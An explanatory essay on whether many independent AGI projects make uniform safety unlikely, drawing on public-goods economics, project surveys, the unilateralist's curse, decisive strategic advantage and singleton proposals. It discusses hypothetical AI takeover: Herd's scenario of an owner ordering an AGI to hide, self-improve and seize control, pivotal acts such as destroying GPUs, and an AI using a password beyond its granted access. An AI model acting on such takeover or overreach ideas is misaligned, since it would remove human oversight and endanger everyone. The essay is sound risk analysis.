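# Whether the number of independent AGI projects makes a uniformly safe outcome unlikely

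## What the question asks

Many companies, states and research groups are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. They differ in their aims, methods and level of care. The question is whether, with so many separate projects, it is reasonable to expect every resulting system to be safe, and how bad it would be if one were not.

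A single system would come close to being an AGI if it could draft a contract, find the fault in a program and design a laboratory experiment, each as well as a competent professional. A chess program is not an AGI, however well it plays, because it can only play chess.

An *AGI project* is an organisation, or a team within one, that is trying to build AGI and makes its own decisions about design and release. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is an AGI project. A firm that builds customer-service software on OpenAI's models is not, because it doesn't design the models or decide when to release them.

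A *safety property* is a feature that keeps a system from causing catastrophe, such as reliably staying within the limits its operators set. Suppose operators ask a system to cut a data centre's electricity bill and give it access only to the cooling controls. It then finds an administrator's password that would make the job easier. A system with the safety property leaves the password alone every time this happens. An *unsafe system* is one that could cause catastrophe and lacks the property, whether by accident or by its maker's choice. A small chatbot that insults its users is not unsafe in this sense, because it is too weak to cause catastrophe.

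*Uniform safety* is the state in which every AGI that is ever run has the safety property. The word "ever" makes this a very demanding standard. If ten projects each build an AGI with this property, uniform safety holds. It no longer holds if an eleventh project builds an AGI without the property two years later, or if somebody obtains a copy of one of the ten and retrains it to ignore its limits, even though the original ten work as before.

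How much the number of projects matters depends on how independent they are. Two projects are independent to the extent that they have different decision-makers, designs, training data and staff. Two teams in one company that need the same executive's permission to release are barely independent. Two companies in different countries are much more independent, but they may still train similar networks on much the same public web text, copy each other's published methods and hire each other's engineers. A flaw in a shared method would appear in both. So a count of organisations can overstate the number of separate chances for something to go wrong.

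### Two claims that need separating

Discussions of this topic often run together two claims:

- Many independent projects make it unlikely that every system is safe.
- Catastrophe follows if even one system is not safe.

These are claims about different things, and evidence for one of them is mostly not evidence for the other. A survey of how carefully developers test their systems bears on whether an unsafe system will appear. It says next to nothing about whether anyone could stop such a system once it was running. The possible states of the world look like this:

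| State of the world | Uniform safety? | Catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Every system is safe | Yes | No |
| Some systems are unsafe, but people or other systems contain them | No | No |
| Some systems are unsafe, and at least one of them overpowers every defence | No | Yes |
| No system is safe | No | Likely, unless people or rival systems hold all of them in check |

Someone who believes that many projects make uniform safety unlikely gives the top row a low probability, but could divide the rest among the other rows in different ways. They might put most of it on containment, and so expect an unsafe system but not a disaster. Someone else might think that a single unsafe system would be fatal but still expect uniform safety, for example because they think only two or three projects will ever get far enough to matter and all of them will use the same well-tested method.

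The claim about numbers is enough to support the advice that no plan should rely on every system being safe. Concluding that we are probably heading for catastrophe requires both claims, and anyone who accepts both has few remedies besides reducing the number of projects or binding all competing developers to the same limit on development.

### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have terms for this from the study of public goods, which benefit a whole community, including members who contributed nothing. They traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each member contributes. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. The community gets the smallest individual contribution under a *weakest-link* rule and the largest under a *best-shot* rule.

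His example of a weakest link, retold in Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each islander builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so a higher dyke elsewhere doesn't protect even the islander who built it. The best-shot rule fits cases where there is one overwhelmingly important prize and any member's effort might win it for everybody. In a search for a cure, for example, patients need only one laboratory to succeed, and the failures of the others do them little harm.

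Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the same rules with city walls. A city may have a single wall whose strength depends on the builders' total effort. If the wall varies in height and attackers can choose where to climb, the city's safety depends on the lowest point. If there are several walls, one behind another, it depends on the highest wall.

AGI safety is a weakest-link problem if one unsafe system is enough to cause a catastrophe, because the outcome then depends on the least careful developer. If one sufficiently capable safe system could protect everyone, safety is closer to a best-shot problem, in which the outcome depends on the most successful developer.

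Hirshleifer found that the usual tendency to contribute too little is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule and more severe under best-shot, so as far as incentives go, a weakest-link problem is the better one to have. A small game from a later textbook, which Brooks reproduces, shows why. Two people each decide whether to pay 1 towards a weakest-link good, and each receives a benefit of 2 only if both pay. If both pay, each comes out 1 ahead. If only one pays, that person loses 1 and the other gets nothing. Neither can benefit without paying, so each has a reason to pay as long as he expects the other to. Under best-shot, everyone would rather somebody else made the effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction with people who contributed in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed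 it.

This may be less reassuring about AGI. The islander builds flood defences because he knows that the sea will otherwise flood his own house. A developer does not have the same reason to take precautions if it doubts that its system could cause a catastrophe, or thinks that being second would be worse.

Varian also worked out how reliability changes as the number of participants grows. In his model, each participant adds effort until the burden of a further unit outweighs the value to him of the extra reliability. Those who find effort more burdensome stop sooner. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by going further than the person who stops first, so even in the best equilibrium the participant who finds effort most burdensome sets the level for everyone. Drawing more participants from a varied population tends to bring in someone who finds it more burdensome still, which lowers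 reliability. Under the best-shot rule, reliability depends on the participant who finds effort least burdensome, so more participants make the system more reliable.

Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the system works with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is the effort that counts, a working system is worth 1 to each developer, and the cost of a unit of effort is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population. A developer with cost c stops adding effort when e^(−x) = c, at which point reliability is 1 − c. Among n developers drawn at random, the highest cost averages n/(n + 1) and the lowest averages 1/(n + 1). Expected reliability under the weakest-link rule is therefore 1/(n + 1), which gives 50% for one developer, 25% for three and 10% for nine. Under best-shot it is n/(n + 1), which gives 75% for three developers and 90% for nine.

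Varian shows, however, that under the weakest-link rule the number of participants makes no difference if they all have identical costs and benefits. When participants differ, a larger group is less safe in his model because it is more likely to include someone for whom taking care is costly. The model also assigns a single probability of failure to the whole system. If each developer instead runs its own separate risk of an accident, the total risk rises with the number of developers, even if all are equally careful.

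Brooks criticises the island example by observing that nothing stops an islander from building a dyke all the way round his own land. Suppose the island is a square and two people own half each. Each has a coastline two side-lengths long. Enclosing one half takes three side-lengths, so it costs 50% more than a dyke of the same height along that half's coast. The enclosed half then stays dry even if the neighbour builds nothing. Cooperation still saves money, since a shared dyke round the coast is four side-lengths long and enclosing both halves takes five. But the island is no longer a true weakest-link case, because people can pay to stop depending on the worst contributor. For AGI, the corresponding question is whether anyone can protect themselves from the least safe project, and how much that would cost.

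Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, also describe intermediate cases, called "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, where the smallest or the largest contribution, respectively, matters most but the others also matter. Their examples include dyke building. AGI safety may well be of this mixed type.

### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, approached the same problem from the side of strategy. He sorted proposals for reducing risk by how much cooperation they need:

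- A *unanimous* strategy needs everyone, and a single defector or a small group can wreck it.
- A *majoritarian* strategy needs most members of some large group to go along, such as the voters of a country.
- A *local* strategy needs only a concentrated effort by a few people with enough talent and money for a specific task.

He thought local strategies were the most plausible in ordinary circumstances, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than changing global politics. In his scheme, speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, and slowing down a dangerous one is a majoritarian strategy. Halting a dangerous technology entirely tends to require unanimity, which he considered impossible to get.

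These strategies correspond closely to the economists' terms. A weakest-link problem calls for a unanimous strategy, because a single holdout can decide the outcome, while a best-shot problem permits a local one. Majoritarian strategies suit the cases in between, where a few bad contributions do damage that the rest can absorb.

Yudkowsky then described the conditions under which each strategy would work for AI. (He calls an AI with reliably good aims "Friendly", which roughly means that it has the safety property.) A majoritarian strategy suffices if one unsafe AI cannot cause a global catastrophe and a majority of safe ones can protect people from the rest. He compared this to human society before nuclear and biological weapons, when defectors could do harm but not end everything. A local strategy works if the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence decides the outcome, since people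 then need to get safety right "in one place and one time". A unanimous strategy is necessary if an unsafe AI could destroy humanity despite the safe ones, and no safe AI could stop people from building more. He thought this last combination unlikely, and hopeless if true, because people who kept building AIs would eventually build an unsafe one, just as anyone who keeps dealing cards from a deck eventually deals the ace of clubs.

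He insisted that nobody can choose which of these worlds we live in. Whether a lone defector can cause a global catastrophe is a fact about what AI systems can do, and he compared it to the speed of light. If the first system decides everything, a strategy of building a broad movement will fail, even if a planner prefers it.

The local case differs from a pure best-shot problem because timing matters. In a search for a cure, the best result wins whenever it arrives. In Yudkowsky's scenario, somebody must succeed on the first try, before anyone else builds a powerful AI to a lower standard, so a safe design that comes second does not help. He wanted to prepare for this case because he expected sharp jumps in machine intelligence. If the jumps did not come, he thought it should be possible to switch to making most AIs safe.

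### The positions and the points in dispute

Three positions recur in the debate:

- With so many independent attempts, at least one will produce an unsafe system, so no plan should rely on every system being safe.
- A few safe systems would be enough, because they could prevent or contain the rest, perhaps through a decisive strategic advantage (enough superiority over all rivals to achieve complete dominance) that leads to a singleton (a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level).
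- Many competing systems would keep one another in check, so that no unsafe one could get far.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call the idea of a dominant first system "One AI" and that of mutual checks "Net of AIs". They class both as global solutions, meaning solutions that deal with every AI in the world rather than just one. Both ideas are compatible with the claim that uniform safety is unlikely, but if either is right, one unsafe system does not necessarily lead to catastrophe.

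People who hold these views disagree on four questions. One is whether projects fail together or separately, which determines how much each additional project adds to the risk. Another is how many projects matter, since a hundred groups may be trying while only a handful are near the front, and how long a leader stays ahead. A third is whether more rivals make each developer less careful, in which case adding projects would also make each one less safe. The last is whether safe systems could contain unsafe ones, which the second claim depends on.

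## The case that many projects make uniform safety unlikely

Turchin and colleagues distinguish global solutions to AI safety, such as an enforced worldwide ban, from local solutions, which affect only one AI. Its makers might give it good goals, or "box" it by cutting it off from the outside world. Most existing proposals are local, and they argue that a local solution can't determine the course of history, because other AIs may appear with different properties.

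Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that reliably gives its AGI the safety property, and publishes it. A second laboratory may never try the method, because it distrusts the results or because the method would make its own system slower. Turchin and colleagues see two ways for a local solution to become global. Something outside the laboratory, such as an international agreement, could spread the method to everyone, or the first AI built with it could become the only power in the world. They also think it unlikely a priori that the team with the best theory of safety will build the first AI, unless an international collaboration does both.

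In steps, the argument is:

1. Making one AI safe is a local solution, which leaves open what other AIs will be like.
2. Many separate projects are trying to build AGI, with different aims and practices, and new ones keep starting.
3. Each project has some chance of producing an unsafe system.
4. These failures are at least partly independent, so the chance of at least one grows with the number of projects.
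5. No rule or authority makes every project use a safe method, or stops the ones that don't.
6. So at least one unsafe system will probably appear sooner or later, and no plan should rely on every system being safe.

Turchin and colleagues use the history of nuclear weapons to suggest that later projects may be less careful than the first. Scientists on the Manhattan Project wrote a report on whether a nuclear explosion could start a chain reaction in the atmosphere. By contrast, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops, and people in India dropped explosives meant for the country's first bomb while assembling it. This is thin evidence, and later AGI projects could instead be safer than the first, since they can copy safety methods that the first one had to invent.

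### How the risk adds up

If each of N projects independently has probability p of producing an unsafe system, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

At p = 5%, that comes to 14% for three projects and 40% for ten. The last two columns of the table use the project counts from the 2017 and 2020 surveys described below.

| Chance that each project fails | 3 projects | 10 projects | 45 projects | 72 projects |
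|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 90% | 97.5% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Nobody has measured p, and 5% is only an illustration. It may be more useful to choose a target and calculate the failure rate it requires. For a 90% chance that all projects are safe, each of ten projects must have a failure rate of about 1% or less. With 72 projects, the limit falls to about 0.15%. Someone who thinks developers can meet that standard has no reason to be alarmed by there being 72 projects.

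The formula holds only if the projects fail independently. If one shared flaw determined whether all of them failed, the chance would stay at 5% however many projects there were. Real projects fall between these two cases, and people disagree about where.

It also treats all projects as equally careful, which they won't be. Nine projects, each with a 1% failure rate, have a 9% chance of producing at least one unsafe system. Adding a tenth with a 30% failure rate raises the chance to 36%. One careless project can therefore add more risk than all the others combined. Turchin and colleagues note that having more independent projects makes it more likely that some will have a very low level of safety, but also that several powerful AIs will emerge together and balance one another.

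Finally, p has to include the chance that a project builds AGI at all. A hobbyist whose AGI would certainly be unsafe, but who has only a one-in-a-million chance of building one, adds a millionth to the total. Applying a 5% failure rate to every organisation that mentions AGI on its website would badly overstate the risk.

### Risk over time

Uniform safety has to last indefinitely, so a project that starts in twenty years matters as much as one that exists now. If an unsafe system has a chance r of appearing each year, and the years are independent, the chance that at least one appears within T years is 1 − (1 − r)^T. A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over ten years, 40% over fifty and 63% over a hundred.

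New projects can push the yearly risk well above 1%. If two new projects finish an AGI each year, and each has a 5% chance of making it unsafe, the yearly risk is just under 10%. After ten years, the chance of at least one unsafe system is 64%. This is the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's comparison with dealing cards until the ace of clubs turns up.

The total risk approaches certainty only if the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough. If the risk is 2% in the first year and halves every year afterwards, the total never exceeds 4%. So anyone who says an unsafe system is bound to appear eventually must also expect safety methods to improve too slowly, or spread too slowly among newcomers, to offset the arrival of new projects.

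### How many projects the surveys found

Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to list every active AGI project and found 45. Earlier surveys had described the technical designs of selected projects. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank Baum directs, repeated the survey in 2020. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 72 projects, with a presence in 37 countries.

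Most of that apparent growth came from better searching. Fitzgerald and colleagues also looked again for projects that had been active in 2017, and raised the count for that year from 45 to 70. By 2020, 13 of those 70 had stopped and 15 new ones had started, bringing the total to 72. This turnover matters for the argument about time, because 85 different projects had been active at some point.

Both surveys relied on public information. The researchers went through the journal and conference proceedings of the AGI research community and searched the web and Google Scholar. In 2020 they also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted a project as active if there was public evidence of work on it in the previous three years, such as a paper or a blog post. They classified each project by its goals, its engagement with safety,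 its size and four other attributes.

In 2020, 38 projects said they wanted to benefit humanity, and 26 said they wanted to advance knowledge or achieve something of intellectual interest. Some gave several goals, and Fitzgerald and colleagues could not identify any for 18 projects. Only three said they wanted to make a profit, although 45 belonged to companies. The researchers saw a partial consensus in these goals but warned that it might conceal disagreement. Projects that want to benefit humanity may have different benefits in mind, such as greater prosperity, freedom or happiness.

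Of the 72 projects, 18 (25%) had dedicated safety efforts. Another 12 acknowledged safety issues but had no dedicated efforts, and four argued that the concerns were misguided. The researchers couldn't find a position for the remaining 38. They took this as a strong sign of widespread neglect, though they noted that some projects may work on safety without saying so publicly. Being among the 18 also didn't guarantee substantial safety work. One Icelandic project qualified because its members had written about safety during self-improvement and argued that certain design principles would make it easy to achieve. The 25% therefore measures visible interest in safety and can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

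Fitzgerald and colleagues called their total a lower bound. They searched mainly in English, and they found six projects that had existed in 2017 but were not publicly visible then. They also had to judge what counts as an AGI project. Most importantly, they excluded projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless building AGI was their explicitly stated goal. There were too many deep learning projects to examine individually. Today's leading systems are based on deep learning, so the survey is a poor guide to who might have built AGI that way.

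In other ways, 72 is too high for the formula. Thirty of the projects were small, with roughly five or fewer full-time staff, and some looked like one person's hobby. Only four were large. Several shared staff or a parent organisation, and DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the largest, collaborated on safety research. In 2019, Turchin and colleagues guessed that the number of AI teams was within an order of magnitude of 100, but thought that around ten major companies did most of the research. The 97.5% in the table assumes 72 equally capable, independent projects, which is more than the survey found.

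### The most optimistic party decides

Well-meaning, careful developers can still release an unsafe system. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members want only the common good and can each take a certain action alone. Each member independently estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful action therefore happens if even one member overestimates its value badly enough, though the group's average estimate may be quite accurate. Larger groups are more likely to contain such a member. They call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*.

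Suppose, for example, that several laboratories could each release much the same powerful model. Releasing it would do one unit of harm, and each laboratory's estimate of the effect has a standard error of one unit, with errors following a bell curve centred on zero. A laboratory wrongly thinks the release beneficial if its estimate is too optimistic by more than one unit, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one laboratory goes ahead is 58% with five laboratories (1 − 0.84^5) and 82% with ten, even though no laboratory in this example is selfish or has a general bias towards release.

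The result depends on how large the harm is compared with the laboratories' errors in judging it. If the release is harmful by two units instead of one, a single laboratory misjudges it only 2% of the time, and at least one of ten does so 21% of the time. Few people would be tempted to release a plainly disastrous system. The curse is more serious when the evidence about a system is poor enough that informed people can disagree widely about whether it is dangerous.

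Bostrom and colleagues give some real examples. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. A grazier named Thomas Austin did so in 1859, believing that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He kept this to himself at first, but when war broke out he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his disclosure was a mistake.

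The model only partly fits AGI. It assumes that everybody judges the same action, and that the action's value doesn't depend on who takes it. But two AGI projects build different systems, and one may be safe to release when the other is not. The model fits better when many parties face the same decision, such as whether to publish a dangerous training method they have all discovered. It also assumes that the parties' errors are independent, but laboratories that read the same test results will tend to make the same mistakes.

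As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which each person becomes less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. One way is to require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In an example where actions are as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold is 0.54 units for a group of two and 1 unit for a group of four. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), includes a cruder rule that only the tallest person able to act may decide. This also removes the bias, because it leaves one judge instead of many. Bostrom and colleagues didn't expect anyone to adopt it, however, and preferred deference to existing laws and institutions. All these remedies rely on the parties wanting the common good, so a developer that would release a harmful system for money has no reason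 to follow them.

The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one member of a group can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that take effect only once every signatory has ratified them. An agreement among AGI developers could fail in this way, because the party most pessimistic about it would decide whether it took effect.

A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, claims that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support their principle. If so, that is a reason to doubt the remedy, since discouraging people from acting alone also prevents some good actions. It doesn't affect the calculation above, which assumes the release is harmful.

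### Obedient systems with many owners

The number of owners could matter even if every project built a system that did what its owner wanted. Turchin and colleagues point out that if someone sold a reliable method for aligning any AI, a buyer could use it to give an AI a dangerous, egoistic goal. Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) builds a scenario on this possibility.

Herd expects the first AGIs to take orders from the people who control them. He thinks making a system follow instructions is easier than giving it humanity's values, and an obedient system lets its owners correct mistakes. People who run AGI projects also like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's.

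Herd thinks the first owner probably would not use the system for a *pivotal act*, meaning an act that prevents anybody else from developing AGI. If AI improves fairly gradually, the first AGI will not have an overwhelming new weapon. It would have to break into rivals' computers to sabotage their work, then keep watch for new projects. The attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war, and the AGI's owners might lack the nerve to try.

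More and more people would then come to control AGIs that can improve themselves. In Herd's scenario, one of these people eventually orders an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Whoever does this first probably wins, and everyone knows it, so even an owner with no wish to rule has a reason to act before somebody else does. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others even though all would be better off cooperating. Here, the number of players keeps growing and the game is played only once.

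These systems stay within the limits their operators set, but they lack the safety property in the full sense because they would carry out a catastrophe if their operators ordered one. The same formula applies to the owners. If each owner independently has a 0.5% chance per year of giving such an order, the chance of at least one order in ten years is 22% with five owners and 63% with twenty. This roughly matches the view Herd reached after discussing the scenario with readers, that people could survive with a handful of such systems under a few governments, though not indefinitely. He noted that the world has so far survived a similar standoff over nuclear weapons, but with only nine participants.

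One reader thought that two of Herd's assumptions conflict. If the first attacker can defeat everyone and prevent new rivals from appearing, the attack is itself a pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be very difficult. If it can't prevent new rivals, it hasn't really won. Someone in the same discussion accepted this logic but replied that a successful act could still be difficult and bloody. Owners might therefore put it off until it became bloodier still, and the one who finally acted might be the worst of them. The scenario is then consistent, but only if a takeover is hard enough to deter the first owners and easy enough for a later one to carry out.

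Herd didn't claim that this outcome was inevitable. He hoped that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI would see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium and use their systems to enforce it.

### From an unsafe system to a catastrophe

By itself, the argument from numbers supports only the first of the two claims, that an unsafe system is likely to appear. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N does not cover what happens afterwards. Estimating the chance of catastrophe also requires q, the chance that a given unsafe system overcomes every defence. If those outcomes are independent as well, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − pq)^N.

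With ten projects and p = 5%, the chance of at least one unsafe system is 40%. The chance of catastrophe is also 40% if nothing can stop such a system (q = 1), but only 5% if defences work nine times out of ten (q = 0.1). With the same defences and 72 projects, the chance of catastrophe is 30%, so good defences help less as the number of projects grows. Herd's assumption that the first attacker probably wins implies a high q, and the number of projects is not evidence for that.

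## The case that a few safe systems could dominate

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N assumes that every project goes ahead. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, starts from much the same arithmetic and asks how to end the sequence of projects early. (In a fast takeoff, an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time.) He reasons that if each project carries some risk of catastrophe, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk.

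If the risk of catastrophe is 5% each year, humanity has an 8% chance of surviving fifty years. Halving the yearly risk raises that chance to 28%, while ending the danger after ten years raises it to 60%. Ending the danger early therefore helps more than making every project twice as safe for all fifty years.

People who think that a few safe systems would be enough expect the danger to end roughly like this:

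1. A careful developer builds the first AGI, and the system has the safety property.
2. The developer's lead over its rivals holds or grows.
3. The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The developer, or the system itself, uses this advantage to prevent later unsafe systems or to make them harmless.

If all of this happens, the number of other groups that were trying makes no difference. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of producing an unsafe system, and a leader whose own system is safe stops all the others with probability s. The chance of at least one unsafe system is then 1 − (1 − p)[s + (1 − s)(1 − p)^(N−1)], which gives these results:

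| Chance that a safe leader stops the rest | 10 projects | 72 projects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 97.5% |
| 50% | 23% | 51% |
| 80% | 12% | 24% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

Even a leader that succeeds only half the time removes a large part of the risk. But the leader's own 5% risk remains in every row, and the table doesn't include any harm the attempt might do, such as starting a war.

### From a lead to a decisive advantage

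The leading developer may have more time for caution than its rivals, which Turchin and colleagues call a "safety time gap". A developer two years ahead can spend one year testing its system and still finish first. Turchin and colleagues suggest gathering the best researchers into one effort, as the Manhattan Project did, partly to create such a gap.

However, the time a leading developer uses for safety work shortens its lead. If it is twelve months ahead and uses nine of them on safety, it has a three-month lead when it begins to act on its advantage. It must also be willing to stop when its tests go badly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a simple model by Joe Carlsmith in which a developer is safe only while its systems stay below the level of capability it knows how to handle. Testing can show that a system is about to pass this level, but the warning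 is little use if the developer feels unable to slow down.

Keeping a lead may also take deliberate effort. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a leader could buy up computing hardware and training data, and make the easy discoveries early so that no rival overtakes it by making them first. The leader's AI might also speed up its own research. Whether leads last is disputed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of abandoning regulation to win an AI race, lists the "durable lead" among three failed assumptions.

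A leading project may still be unable to dominate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in *Superintelligence* (2014) for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage needed depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

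Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this dependence against the plan. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. Those who expect a decisive advantage often seem to assume that at some level, AI can overpower anyone one level behind. Perhaps, though, a developer at level 30 can dominate rivals at level 15 but not at level 29. It would then need a very long lead, which rivals could shorten by stealing the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that AI will quickly lead to military dominance. Armies need large numbers of weapons such as drones, which have to be manufactured.

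A small project would need an enormous jump in productivity to dominate. In the discussion below Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group post on Bostrom's book, one participant responded to an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this too strict, because controlling a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a 10,000-fold increase would still leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A project with a budget of $100 billion would need a hundredfold increase to match a billion-dollar team that had grown 10,000-fold.

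Christiano did see one way a small group might jump ahead, which was a sudden change in the relative value of different resources. If the ability to do AI research went from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this fairly unlikely, and even less likely if people expected the change.

A superpower would start much closer to dominance. Turchin and colleagues suggest that an AI built or seized by the United States or China could draw on secret intelligence, nuclear weapons and vast sums of money. They also cite Kaj Sotala's argument that an AI could confer a decisive advantage without improving itself, if it were good enough at designing weapons or planning military and political strategy. This is probably the most plausible way for a lead to become dominance, since it doesn't require explosive growth in the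 AI's abilities. It also gives the advantage to a government, which may have aims besides preventing unsafe AI.

The nearest historical test is the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 to 1949. One participant in the reading group thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities during those years. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can settle this, but the disagreement shows that a leader may struggle to know whether its advantage is decisive without trying to use it.

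### What a leader could do with the advantage

Dewey lists four strategies that could plausibly end the period of risk:

- *International coordination*, in which governments jointly restrict or control dangerous projects.
- A *sovereign AI*, a superintelligent system that acts independently on a global scale.
- An *AI-empowered project*, whose members use AI under their own direction to gain the power they need.
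- Some *other decisive technological advantage*, which comes from a technology other than AI.

According to Turchin and colleagues, he also distinguishes a proactive AI, which prevents others from building AI, from a reactive one, which only limits the harm of other takeoffs or ensures they are safe. A proactive system might disable the computers of a laboratory about to train an AGI. A reactive one might let the laboratory finish, then shut down the new system if it tried to copy itself onto other machines.

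A proactive strategy achieves uniform safety, however many projects there were at the start, if it begins before anyone has run an unsafe AGI and never fails. Under a reactive strategy, unsafe systems may still appear, but they don't lead to catastrophe. This requires less interference with other people's research than prevention does, but the defences must work every time.

A leader that could keep up either strategy indefinitely would probably turn the world into a *singleton*, with itself as the one agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that such an agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

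A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom stresses that a singleton can contain a great variety of people and groups with different aims, as a liberal state does. A machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as a ban on certain weapons, and otherwise leave people so free that they hardly noticed it. The main attraction is that any singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races, which may be insoluble in a world with many independent powers at the top.

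Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, describes a temporary version. His AI Nanny is an AGI that keeps the world under control while people work out how to build something better. It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and command of many robots. Its builders would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose. It would block technologies that threatened its task, and would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he called somewhat arbitrary. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a Nanny that holds back dramatically superhuman AI forever.

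Goertzel argues from five premises. He holds that nobody can practically halt the advance of technology. He expects that small groups will be able to do more damage with fewer resources, and that people will become less able to monitor them. He also holds that a Nanny is much easier to build than a superintelligence that would reliably produce a good future, and that a permanent restriction on new technology would be undesirable.

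Goertzel's claim that a Nanny would be easier to build is the most doubtful of these. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggest that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a safe self-improving AI. Goertzel answers this kind of objection by arguing that keeping an AI's goals fixed while it radically rewrites itself is especially hard, and that the Nanny would never rewrite itself. But he also says that the Nanny might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. People could hardly check the work of such a system. Turchin and colleagues therefore consider weaker versions, the simplest of which is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving systems.

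A *pivotal act*, which Herd thought the first owner of an AGI would probably avoid, requires less than a Nanny. Yudkowsky's usual example is a system that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He meant it as a rough guide to how powerful the system would have to be, not as a plan. Although a pivotal act is a single deed, in practice it may differ little from a singleton, which is a lasting order. Factories could make new chips, so somebody would have to keep stopping them until a permanent solution existed.

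### War and the law

In all these plans, the leader must deal with the people it wants to stop. Turchin and colleagues point out that if an American AI prevented China from building its own, this might count as an act of war under international law. Worse, other countries could respond before the AI was finished. They compare the AI to nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's "doomsday machine", a bomb able to kill everyone, whose mere construction could be more provocative than a nuclear attack.

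*On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* finds it reasonable to expect that countries facing a rival's superintelligence would consider preventive action, up to outright war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list sabotage and missile strikes on data centres among the likely means, and think no developer can currently defend itself against a well-resourced state that uses them. This weakens the case that a few safe systems could dominate, because an attack could end a developer's lead before it became decisive.

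Defenders of the plan reply that a reactive leader threatens its rivals less, since they can go on building AI as long as their systems do no harm. A leader might also win people over peacefully. Turchin and colleagues imagine an AI so good at finding agreements that everyone wants it as a negotiator. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, preventive war is especially plausible when the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. Giving rivals a share of the benefits and a right to inspect the system would make such a promise easier to believe. The political scientist Sarah Kreps goes further, arguing in Perry World House's collection of commissioned papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that faster AGI development could make the strategic situation more stable.

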